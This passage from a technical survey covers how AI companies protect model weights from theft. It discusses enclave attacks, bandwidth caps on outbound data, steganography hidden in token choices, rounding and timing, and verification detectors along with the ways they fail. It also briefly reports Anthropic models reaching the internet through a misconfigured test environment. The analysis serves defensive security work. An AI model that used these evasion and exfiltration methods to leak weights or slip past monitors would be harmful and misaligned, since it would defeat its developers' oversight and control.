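All three attacks require access to the inside of a server, and TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. Whoever runs the machine can get both without difficulty. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for monitoring memory traffic at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. WireTap extracted its key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. KU Leuven, which led the work on Battering RAM, warned that data-centre maintenance staff could carry out that attack without leaving a trace.

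For an AI company, the theft of an attestation key could be worse than the theft of data from one machine. With an extracted key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false attestation for any computer, even one with no protection. They could also pass off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and they ran language model software outside any enclave while it passed the checks. A company that relied on such checks would send the decryption key for its weights to the spy, who would then need only a copy of the encrypted weights.

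Without entering the company's building, the spy could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home, and pose as a genuine enclave. Guards at the company's data centre would prevent this only if the company also refused to send keys to processors it didn't recognise. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of approved processors or proof of where a machine is, and several blockchain projects have begun to introduce both. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify their machines by the certificates issued for them.

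Neither Intel nor AMD plans a complete fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Intel says that an optional integrity mode on recent processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how existing processors encrypt memory. AMD declined to provide any mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a report from members of the Battering RAM team. However, in December 2025 AMD released fixes for a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that attack out of scope too.

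Guarded buildings make these attacks harder, as *TEE Anchor* notes, but they do not help against attacks that use only software. AMD's processors sign attestations with a key that depends on their firmware version, so that a chip running old, flawed firmware can't pass as up to date. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the root secret behind these keys from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors without touching the hardware. Tom's Hardware reports another attack on SEV-SNP, called Fabricked, in which the motherboard's firmware skips two steps that should lock the settings for routing memory traffic. The host can then read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestations. AMD's threat model covers this attack because it treats that firmware as untrusted.

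### Gaps in AI accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026, for companies that expect attacks by the most capable governments. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget would easily cover a $1,000 interposer and probably a bribe for a technician.

Current accelerators have several gaps in their protection. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on an enclave in the host's CPU. If an attacker breaks the CPU's protection, as TEE.fail did, the GPU's protection may fail as well. The standard calls for accelerators that control access to their own memory, so that even a host with full privileges can't override the setting. Such an accelerator would block the host's access before decrypting any data and restore it only after encrypting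 the results.

Data must also be unencrypted while an accelerator computes with them. The standard therefore requires tamper protection around the computing cores and any memory that holds unencrypted data, possibly with a mechanism that erases the data when it detects an intrusion. It also requires encryption on the links between accelerators, which a spy could otherwise tap.

The gap closest to the confinement problem allows what Thiergart and colleagues call *composition attacks*. An accelerator that runs only signed code can check each operation, but the host usually decides which operations to run and in what order. A hostile host can therefore leak data by combining operations that are harmless on their own. For example, if one approved operation copies a block of memory and another sends a block of results to the user, the host could copy the weights into the results block and then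 send it. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. Lampson's file-lock leak exploited the same weakness.

Thiergart and colleagues see two promising ways to stop a host from rearranging approved operations. The first is to have the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that does not rely on the ordinary processor for security. The second is to combine many operations into a few larger *fused kernels* and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. An AI company could do this without waiting for a manufacturer, but it would make the company's software more complicated. New hardware features take years to develop, so the standard urges companies to negotiate with manufacturers while the chips are still being designed. It also urges them to test a sample of the chips on delivery. With either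 remedy, the approved sequence still has to end by sending out the model's answer.

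## Capping the data rate out of a weight enclave

A company that serves a model to the public can't stop all data from leaving the machines that run it, because the model's answers have to reach users. But it can limit how much data leaves in a given time, whichever channel a thief uses.

### The arithmetic of a leak

A simple division gives the time that a theft takes:

leak time = size of the stolen copy / rate available to the thief

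A terabyte is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, so for stealing one to take at least a year, the company has to limit the thief to a total of about 250 kilobits per second. The table compares this rate with the Orange Book's upper threshold of 100 bits per second and with the 44 megabits per second that Han and Talbot measured on a GPU. It also includes two smaller secrets, a 256-bit encryption key and 100 megabytes of source code.

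| Rate available to the thief | 256-bit key | 100 megabytes of code | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 25 years | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 3 months | 2,500 years |
| 250 kilobits per second | 1 millisecond | 53 minutes | 1 year |
| 44 megabits per second | 6 microseconds | 18 seconds | 2 days |

Ordinary equipment can enforce a limit of this size. A serial link, which sends bits one at a time over a wire, commonly offers 230,400 bits per second. If the link could go no faster, sending a terabyte over it would take at least 400 days, even if a thief controlled the computers at both ends.

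The limit applies to all the exits together. If ten data centres hold the same weights and each has its own cap of 250 kilobits per second, a thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in about five weeks. The thief can also stop for a month and resume, because the stolen pieces remain useful as long as the company keeps using the same weights.

How long the theft should take depends on whether the company expects to notice it. If the cap has to work even when nobody notices, leaking the weights must take longer than they will be worth stealing. If the company is confident of catching any theft within 30 days, it can set the cap at 3 megabits per second, because a terabyte of weights would take about 31 days to leak at that rate. This cap leaves twelve times as much room for legitimate traffic as one that makes the leak take a year, but it fails if the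 thief can avoid detection.

### Secrets too small for a cap

A cap that protects weights does almost nothing to protect a key. Even at 1 bit per second, which is far too slow to serve a chatbot, a key leaks within minutes. The small message criterion is a better test for secrets of this size. Source code is also at risk. A thief who obtained a company's training software in under an hour would not have the model but might be able to build a similar one.

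A stolen decryption key is useful only if the thief also has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup or an intercepted delivery. In that case the cap no longer matters, because the weights have already left by another route. A thief with a stolen attestation key can trick the company into sending the decryption key.

Other keys give access to the model without exposing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program send queries to a model. They used it for work outside their assignments, and for about two weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights, and a rate cap would not have helped,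 because the key was tiny and the answers to the contractors' queries left through the model's normal output channel.

A company can make some stolen credentials less useful by checking where requests come from. Anthropic says its sensitive systems reject even valid credentials if the request comes from outside approved network locations. This works for a password that the company's own computers check, but not for a decryption key, which the thief can use on any computer.

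### Greenblatt's upload limits

Ryan Greenblatt worked out in 2024 how a company might serve customers under a cap. His proposal appears in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from an AI safety research organisation. It splits the service between two data centres:

1. The *outer* data centre receives a user's query, gives it a number and sends both to the *inner* data centre, the only one that holds the weights. If the model makes random choices as it writes, the outer data centre also sends the random numbers to use.
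2. The inner data centre generates the answer, compresses it and sends it back with the query's number.
3. The outer data centre decompresses the answer and passes it to the user.

The cap applies only to data leaving the inner data centre. Queries go in and don't need to be sent back out, so they don't count towards it. This greatly reduces the amount of data the cap must allow, because models probably read many more *tokens* (words or pieces of words) than they write.

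The compression relies on a weaker model that the company can accept losing, with a copy in each data centre. Before each token of the answer, the weaker model estimates the probability of every token that could come next. A method called *arithmetic coding* then uses about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits to encode a token that had probability *p*. A token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 93% takes 0.1 bits, and one with a probability of 0.1% takes 10. The copy in the outer data centre makes the same estimates from the text received so far, which allows the bits to be turned back into tokens. Without compression, each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits.

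Greenblatt thought it plausible that this method could shrink answers a hundredfold, to about 0.1 bits per token, but stressed that he was very uncertain. His colleague Fabien Roger tried a version on Pythia, a family of small open models, and got below 1 bit per token. Compression improved as the models grew, but reaching 0.1 bits seemed unlikely without further measures. One option is to train the strong model to prefer wording that the weaker model can predict, as long as the answers stay nearly as good.

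At such low rates, packet headers can take up more data than the text sent with them. Users like to see an answer appear as the model writes it, which requires many small messages. Ten compressed tokens for each of 128 users come to about 128 bits, while the headers on an ordinary internet packet take up at least 320 bits. Greenblatt therefore assumed that the company would write its own protocol to send answers in batches with short labels. Long headers would also give a thief more places to put stolen data.

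Greenblatt listed several ways to send less:

- If the model writes several answers and picks the best, only the best needs to leave.
- The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can usually stay inside.
- Researchers who use the model heavily can work on computers in an intermediate data centre beside the inner one, with a second limit on what leaves that building.

To enforce the limit, he proposed splitting the light in the outgoing optical fibre so that several independent devices could count the data. Some could come from unusual manufacturers, in case devices from the usual ones had hidden flaws. The cable should also be unable to carry the weights quickly, so that the limit would hold even if every counter failed.

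Counting bits misses information carried by the timing of messages. If a message can leave at any of 1,024 moments, the choice of moment carries another 10 bits. Greenblatt thought a company could keep this leak negligible, though perhaps only if the thief had not taken over the computers that operate the cable. Sending a fixed-size message at every clock tick, with padding when there is nothing to send, would apply Lampson's masking and enforcement to the cable and remove the choice.

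The rest of the design is meant to leave a thief with only physical methods. The inner data centre would have thick walls, shielding against radio signals and a single entrance, where guards would search everyone who left. Greenblatt gave the plan about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past physical security, and gave compression and upload limits about a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence. He said he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post, so these odds are a personal guess.

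In the LessWrong comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one commenter suggested isolating the most trusted software on a separate processor. The same commenter noted that a hardware flaw might leak only a small amount of the weights at a time, which somebody could store elsewhere. Another defended the cap, saying that its simplicity lets its designers make stronger arguments about it than about most security measures. That is an advantage over the searches for covert channels in whole operating systems, which took years and still missed some.

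### Whether the answers outweigh the weights

Whether a rate cap can protect the weights depends mainly on how much output the model produces compared with its own size. If its lifetime output is thousands of times larger than the weights, a cap high enough to let the answers out will also let the weights out in a short time.

Greenblatt argued that the two should be roughly comparable for a company's best model. The *Chinchilla* rule of thumb is that a developer gets the most from its training budget with about 20 tokens of text per *parameter*, one of the numbers that make up the weights. He also argued that a company expecting to generate far more tokens than it used in training would do better to spend more on training. The model's lifetime output should therefore be at most ten to a hundred times the number of training tokens.

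These assumptions allow a wide range of outcomes. Suppose each parameter takes up one byte. If the model writes as many tokens as it trained on, its output is 2.5 times the size of the weights at 1 bit per token, and a quarter of their size at 0.1 bits per token. If it writes a hundred times as much, the ratios become 250 and 25. The argument also doesn't apply to models that companies train on more text so that they can be smaller and cost less to run.

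Greenblatt's worked example was a hypothetical GPT-6 that takes up 100 terabytes and writes a short book for every person on Earth. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens come to 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens. At his optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books take up 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, closer to Roger's result, they take up 100 terabytes, and a thief who could somehow use the whole allowance would get a complete copy.

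He later added a note that the plan looked somewhat less promising because developers had begun to favour smaller models that do more computing for each answer. He thought this mattered less than it first appeared, since much of the extra computing produces reasoning that users don't need to receive.

Repeating the estimate for 2026 takes some guesswork, because companies seldom publish the size or traffic of their best models. In February 2026, Anthropic described its weights only as "multi-terabyte". The table shows how long outgoing traffic would take to equal the weights in size, assuming a 2-terabyte model. The assumed traffic is 1 trillion tokens a day for a public service, about what Greenblatt projected for GPT-6, and 10 billion a day for a model that only a company's own researchers use.

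| Assumed output | 17 bits per token | 1 bit per token | 0.1 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service, 1 trillion tokens a day | 23 hours | 16 days | 160 days |
| Internal use, 10 billion tokens a day | 3 months | 4.4 years | 44 years |

On these assumptions, a cap alone cannot protect a popular public model for a year, even with Greenblatt's best compression. It can protect a model in internal use, with compression that Roger's small experiment suggests is achievable, because internal traffic is a hundred times lower. A company could therefore get much of this protection by keeping its most dangerous model from the public or running it for a small number of customers.

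The table assumes that the thief takes the entire allowance, which would leave users with no answers. A thief who can take only 1% needs a hundred times as long, so 16 days becomes 4.4 years. Greenblatt expected the usable share to be small. To get more, the thief would have to invent a huge number of fake queries or alter real answers, which users might notice. The share depends on how well the company can detect data hidden in answers.

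Unused capacity makes theft easier. A cap has to allow for the busiest hour of the day, and if demand in that hour is twice the average, half of the total allowance goes unused. A thief could use that half to send out weights without changing any real answer. The company can guard against this by calculating how many bits each answer should need and investigating any surplus.

### Smaller copies of the weights

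The copy a thief needs may be much smaller than the file on the company's disks. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and rounding it to 4 bits usually makes a language model only slightly worse. A thief who can run software inside the enclave can round the weights before sending anything. At a data rate that would leak a terabyte of 16-bit weights in a year, the 4-bit copy would take three months.

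The company should therefore base its cap on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing. If a one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per parameter would still be worth stealing when rounded to 4 bits, making the leak take a year requires a cap of about 63 kilobits per second rather than 250. The model in the table could have 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, in which case rounding to 4 bits would halve every time shown.

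Rounding reduces the size by a fixed factor, and Greenblatt expected compression in general to do the same. A thief could try for a greater reduction by training a small model inside the data centre to imitate the large one, and stealing that instead. The training would occupy many GPUs for a long time, which would be hard to hide. Greenblatt was not convinced that this would be easier than stealing the company's training software and using it elsewhere.

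A company can also make partial copies lose their value. Reordering the neurons within a layer of a language model does not change its answers, provided that their connections move with them. Greenblatt suggested shuffling the neurons regularly, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. The thief would then have to use much more bandwidth or sort the neurons into a standard order after every shuffle, which might be hard to do discreetly. With enough access and effort, however, the thief can undo the shuffling.

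### Weight enclaves in the SL5 standard

The name SL5, for Security Level 5, comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The report described five levels of security, with the highest, SL5, meant to withstand the most capable governments. For SL5, it recommended physical limits on the bandwidth between the outside world and networks that hold weights. It also recommended isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that can run a model without exposing its weights.

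Thiergart and colleagues turn the bandwidth recommendation into a detailed design. Their *SL5 network* has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains the weight enclaves, whose machines train, run, fine-tune or examine the model using only software the company has tested and signed. Everything that does not need the weights stays in the wider SL5 network, including weaker models and experiments run by AI systems.

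Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave each weight enclave. The cap has to be low enough to prevent the theft of the weights even if nobody detects the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues do not give a figure for the cap. The company chooses one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, which is how Gligor thought officials should set limits on covert channels.

The design explicitly assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. If they are not, Thiergart and colleagues say that the company needs other controls. The assumption is more plausible here than in Greenblatt's proposal because the public cannot reach anything on the SL5 network. The main intended user is a company close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. Its traffic would be closer to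 the second row of the table than to the first.

The company can reduce the traffic further by doing more of the work inside the enclave. It can remove the model's reasoning from each response, combine many results into one, or extract only the information that someone needs. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the strong model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a weaker model in the wider network would carry out. A plan of 2,000 tokens is about 34,000 bits even without compression and would cross a 250-kilobit-per-second link in about a seventh of a second. The code and results it leads to could be thousands of times longer, but they would not have to cross the capped link.

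Training a model across several sites is much harder under this design. The sites normally have to exchange updates to all the parameters, and a full set of updates can be as large as the weights. At 250 kilobits per second, a single exchange of a terabyte would take a year. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit direct network connections between weight enclaves and require transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. They suggest that some forms of training might work with one delivery a day, but call this speculative and list distributed training as an open question.

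Those deliveries bring back the problem of small secrets. If a spy intercepts a drive and a Trojan horse in the enclave leaks the drive's key, the spy has the whole model. The company could reduce this risk by using a new key for each delivery and keeping it inside tamper-resistant hardware that never reveals it to other software. The company would still need guards for the drives.

Thiergart and colleagues combine the cap with monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden messages. Content filters and network rules can fail, so a company has good reason to limit the volume of data as well. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such failure, in which Anthropic's models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment.

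Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the contributors to the standard, although Thiergart and colleagues caution that not everyone they thank endorses the whole document. The SL5 Task Force (2026), the group behind the draft, updated its web edition on 4 June 2026 but kept the version number 0.1 and the March draft's rule on outbound bandwidth.

### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data, which it calls *egress bandwidth controls*, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They were among more than 100 new security measures. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes most of the main measures as established good practice, but describes these controls as more experimental and "preliminary".

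These controls rely on detection more than the SL5 design does. Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, explains that security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing the weights. The company expected its limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected, but it had not reached that point in 2025. Anthropic also reported an immediate benefit: setting limits had forced its staff to find out what data were leaving its systems and how.

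In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said only that the controls make large thefts slower and easier to detect. None of these documents gives the limit in bits per second, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic has good reason not to tell thieves how much traffic they can use, but the secrecy also prevents the public from checking how strong the cap is.

The controls belong to a level of protection that is not designed to stop the most dangerous attackers. Anthropic aims to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop governments that target it specifically, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. Both are likely sources of the Trojan horse that a cap is meant to contain. Some critics doubt that the company meets even the narrower aim, and the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting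 its RSP security* argues that it probably does not.

Anthropic has also studied stricter isolation. *Previous goals* includes a February 2026 plan to simulate, on a very small scale, how Anthropic's staff would work with isolated networks and only limited remote connections. In May the company wrote that it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist.

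The 19 October 2026 update in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is more positive. The company had built prototype environments and used them mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down. It had done less on the matching physical security. It had begun adding some of the necessary controls to its production systems and planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". Those systems produce the answers customers receive, so Anthropic will have to decide how much data each isolated environment may send out.

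## Weights hidden in ordinary model outputs

A chatbot's answer is the modern equivalent of the bill in Lampson's article. Both have to leave the system, and a hostile program can hide data in either. Lampson's bill could carry just under 20 bits, while one long answer can carry hundreds. A popular service sends millions of answers a day.

### How much text can hide

A language model does not settle on a single answer. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. The *entropy* of the choice measures, in bits, how open it is:

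*H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

The sum covers all the tokens, and *p* is the probability of each. The entropy is zero if one token is certain, 0.47 bits if two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely.

A hostile server can choose tokens according to secret data instead of at random. If the text doesn't have to look honest, the server can send any token, which carries about 17 bits but produces gibberish. If the text has to look honest, entropy sets the limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses Shannon's theory to show that no scheme can reliably send more bits than the entropy of the text it produces. It also cites a 2002 theorem that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a sender can come close to this limit while an efficient test flags its text hardly more often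 than honest text.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated what this means for weight theft. They used a 2020 result that hid up to 5 bits per word, roughly a tenth of the 40 bits a five-letter word normally takes up. They assumed that the thief controls 200,000 accounts on a service with 100 million daily users. The table applies their figures to a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, or 3.6 terabytes.

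| What each account receives in a day | Bits per account | Time to leak the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 240,000 | 16 years |
| The text and one image | 12 million | 4 months |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 243 million | 6 days |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 4 hours |

Brown and colleagues assumed that a tenth of the bits in images, sound and video could also carry hidden data, and said the true share might be higher. A company can avoid the risks in the last three rows if the machines with the weights send out only text, and separate machines turn it into pictures or speech. Text is still not entirely safe, because a thief who first compresses the weights 32-fold, as Brown and colleagues assume in their main estimates, would cut the time in the text row from 16 years to about six months.

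### Filters that see only the text

The simplest defence is to search outgoing text for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of digits. This stops a thief who sends the weights as plain numbers, but not one who encodes them as words.

Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed measuring *perplexity*, which is how poorly a reference model predicts a text. If the model gives each token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is 8. Ordinary answers should have a low perplexity and encoded weights a high one, so a small model could check all outgoing data and block anything above a set perplexity. Karvonen pointed out that the filter could make many mistakes and still be useful. If the company let through 100 megabytes of flagged text a day, stealing 2 terabytes that way would take 20,000 days.

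The weakness of this filter is that it has to let honest answers through, and honest answers contain entropy. A commenter on Karvonen's post objected that a thief could hide any data in the remaining entropy. The commenter argued that compression is better than filtering, because the company can compress any text predictable enough to pass the filter and use a physical cap to limit all the data that leaves. Karvonen replied that a company could use both, and that the filter would still force the thief to hide less data in each token. He also thought the filter would work best against a thief who controlled only some of the machines.

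A server can easily pass a test based on average surprise by adjusting how randomly it chooses tokens. In a later experiment, reported in *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues replaced a model with a cruder version and made this adjustment until the average surprise matched that of the original. A detector relying on average surprise then did little better than guessing. The experiment tested a degraded model rather than hidden data, but a thief could adjust the average in the same way.

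### Re-running the model with the same random numbers

A company can find out which random numbers the server was supposed to use, information that a text filter ignores. Computers normally generate these numbers from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the company knows the prompt, the model and the seed, it can work out which token the server should have picked at every position.

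Many servers pick tokens by the *Gumbel-Max* method. The model gives each token a score, and the server adds a random number, generated from a seed, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the model scores "big" at 2.0 and "large" at 1.5, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the server should write "large". If it writes "big" instead, no perplexity filter would catch the error, because "big" is also a natural word.

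Rinberg and colleagues build a verification system on this idea:

1. A trusted machine between the model's server and the public records each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate *verification server*, with its own trusted copy of the model, picks some of the records at random.
3. It feeds the prompt and the answer through the model together and calculates the correct token at each position, given the text before it.
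4. It scores each token by how plausible it was under that seed, and the company's security team investigates large discrepancies.

Feeding in the whole answer prevents one wrong token from distorting all the later comparisons. It is also typically three to five times as efficient as generating the answer, because the model can process all the positions at once.

The company can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100 of them. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte answers would have to check only about one in 40,000. The sample has to be unpredictable, or the thief will hide the data in answers that nobody checks.

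### Why honest servers sometimes disagree

Two honest runs can give different tokens, so a difference doesn't by itself prove tampering. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order on a GPU can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If the totals for "big" and "large" were 2.600 and 2.601, a rounding difference could change which is higher.

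Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible tokens. Engineers can remove much of the variation by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. But this works only if the server and the verifier have the same hardware and software, and large companies often use several types of GPU.

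Rounding errors can make an honest server send a different token when two tokens nearly tie. A thief can hide some weight data in the outputs by making a server send the wrong token only in these cases, because the server then looks much like an honest one.

Rinberg and colleagues call a token *safe* if a small rounding difference could explain it. Any other token is *suspicious* if it is among the model's likeliest choices before the random numbers are added, and *dangerous* if it is not. A safe token can hide at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, where *n* is the number of tokens that the verifier would have accepted at that position, so it can hide nothing when *n* is 1. If the cut-off is the eight likeliest choices, a suspicious token can hide at most 3 bits, and a dangerous one can hide the full 17 or so bits.

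### The security game and its assumptions

Rinberg and colleagues define success and failure through a game. The thieves, a hostile server and an outside receiver, may agree on any method in advance. The server then gets a random seed and a random string of bits that stands for the weights. It writes an answer, and a *warden* that also has the seed decides whether to flag it. The thieves win if the warden lets the answer through and the receiver recovers every bit of the string. A warden is secure if it rarely flags honest answers and the thieves can do little better than guessing the string.

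Their limits on hidden data depend on several assumptions:

- The server can't leak data through timing or any other side channel.
- Nobody can alter the log, and no answer leaves without a matching prompt.
- The verification server runs honest code and doesn't leak the weights itself.
- The thieves can't predict which answers it will check.
- The thieves can't choose the seed, or keep trying new ones until a convenient answer comes up.

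In the most general theorem, both the server and the receiver know the seed. The number of hidden bits is then at most the logarithm of the number of answers the warden would accept. However, the theorem doesn't show that a company can have both a small leak and few false alarms. Its guarantee about false alarms is informative only if the threshold is so loose that the leak is as large as it would be without a warden. Evidence for a useful balance between leakage and false alarms therefore has to come from measurements.

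Two further theorems assume that the receiver doesn't know the seed. As a rough model, Rinberg and colleagues suppose that 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. If the server has limited time to search for favourable answers, it can hide about 0.02 bits per token.

The other theorem requires the server to commit to each token before it receives the random numbers for the next. This should give a tighter limit, but the formula as printed gives 0.86 bits per token. The formula appears to assume that a token outside the server's control is almost always wrong, which would let the receiver recover the right value by reversing it. Such a token is right about half the time, and correcting for this gives roughly 0.0003 bits per token.

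### What the measurements show

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted the tokens the verifier would accept and added up how much data those could carry, without hiding any actual messages. The total is a worst case for any method of hiding data. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the channel, which they describe as a slowdown of more than 200 times.

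The half-percent figure is relative to a server that can send any token, which carries about 17 bits, so it leaves about 0.085 bits per token. A thief whose text had to look natural might have managed only 1 bit per token to begin with, and would be slowed by a factor of about 12. This is still valuable, because it would extend the theft of a 2-terabyte model through a busy public service from 16 days to about six months.

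The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives a rate below 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10<sup>−2</sup>%, or 0.01%. The charts use percentages, so the lower figure is probably right and the abstract is probably missing a percent sign. If the verifier wrongly flags 0.01% of tokens, about 5% of honest 500-token answers will contain a flagged token, compared with nearly all of them at 1%.

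One of the paper's examples also has a problem with units. In it, a 1-terabyte model sits behind "1000Gb" of traffic a day, and verification extends the time needed to steal the weights from about 1 day to more than 200. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and at 1,000 gigabits a day, sending a terabyte would take 8 days. The example works only if "Gb" means gigabytes.

### A stricter test in 2026

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested verification against servers that actually altered their tokens. The test is not a fully independent check, because Keri Warr of Anthropic also worked on the two 2025 papers. Rinberg and colleagues also used two of the four models in their experiments.

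The first alarm used Rinberg and colleagues' scoring and went off as soon as a token was classed as dangerous. It went off in at least 98% of honest runs of 250 answers, because honest servers sometimes pick an unlikely token by chance, and a rounding difference at that point looks dangerous. It never detected a thief who didn't know the seed, because that thief used only likely tokens, so the wrong ones were classed as suspicious rather than dangerous.

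The false alarms are unsurprising because those runs contained between 52,000 and 112,000 tokens, and even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce 5 to 11 alarms in each. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine scores over time, and their limit on hidden data does count suspicious tokens. The test therefore shows only that the scores need a better rule for raising an alarm.

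Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' own detector combines evidence from many answers. It looks for wrong tokens where the right one had a clear lead, because rounding rarely causes such errors.

1. The company measures how often honest answers contain such an error, and takes a cautious upper estimate.
2. The evidence starts at 1. After each answer, the detector multiplies it by a larger number if the answer contains such an error and a smaller one if it doesn't.
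3. The detector chooses the two numbers so that honest answers don't raise the evidence on average. If 10% of honest answers contain such an error, it could use 5.5 and 0.5, which average 1.
4. The alarm goes off if the evidence reaches 200.

The chance that honest traffic ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the detector runs. Allowing for errors in the first step raises the total risk of a false alarm to 1%. In practice the detector runs seven versions of this test, each with a different definition of a clear lead, and averages their evidence.

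The table shows results for a thief who doesn't know the seed and one who does. The thief who knows the seed can see where two tokens nearly tie and change the output only there. For that thief, the table gives the highest rate tested.

| Model | Without the seed: bits per token | Answers before alarm (median) | With the seed: bits per token | Detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
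| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The detector caught the thief who lacked the seed every time and raised no false alarms. It mostly failed to catch the thief who had the seed on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token. Their honest runs differed on about 1.7% of tokens, versus about 0.5% for the other two models, perhaps because a small rounding difference can change which part of the network the model uses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to confirm this.

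At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a 2-terabyte model from a service that generates a trillion tokens a day would take about 17 months. If the model generates only 10 billion tokens a day for a company's own staff, the theft would take over 140 years. But a 128-bit key would fit into about 15 answers.

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the prompts resemble those used to measure honest behaviour, and the company must measure that behaviour before anyone compromises the server. The receivers in these tests needed to see the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some companies don't reveal. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that a thief could still use a slower method that needs only the text.

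### Masking an answer, its length and its timing

Verification resembles Lampson's masking. The verifier computes the answer independently, as Lampson's customer computed the bill, so the untrusted program can no longer vary its answer. The masking is incomplete, however, because rounding still allows a little variation and the company may check only a sample of the answers, after they have been sent.

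Rinberg and colleagues mention a stricter arrangement in which every answer must pass the check before it is sent, and the server must generate a new one if it fails. The company would then have to re-run every answer, which might increase the computing used to generate answers by a fifth to a third. Users would also have to wait for the check.

Even a perfectly verified answer can carry data in its length or timing. Rinberg and colleagues recommend padding or cutting answers to standard lengths and sending them at a steady pace, but they don't estimate the overhead. In Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' honest test run, Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 209 tokens per answer, with a limit of 512. Padding every answer to the limit would have multiplied the traffic by about 2.4. A service that averages 500 tokens but allows 10,000 would have to send 20 times as much.

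Padding hides an answer's length from someone tapping an encrypted connection, but not from a customer working with the thief, who receives the answer. Verification should help more against that customer. The model ends an answer by producing a special token, so a verifier can also check whether the answer stopped in the right place.

Timing is a bigger problem because the verifier checks only the text. If the server sends each token as soon as it is generated, and the receiver can tell a short delay from a long one, the delays carry up to 1 bit per token, about 12 times Rinberg and colleagues' limit for the text itself. To prevent this, a trusted machine outside the enclave has to collect each answer and control when it is released.

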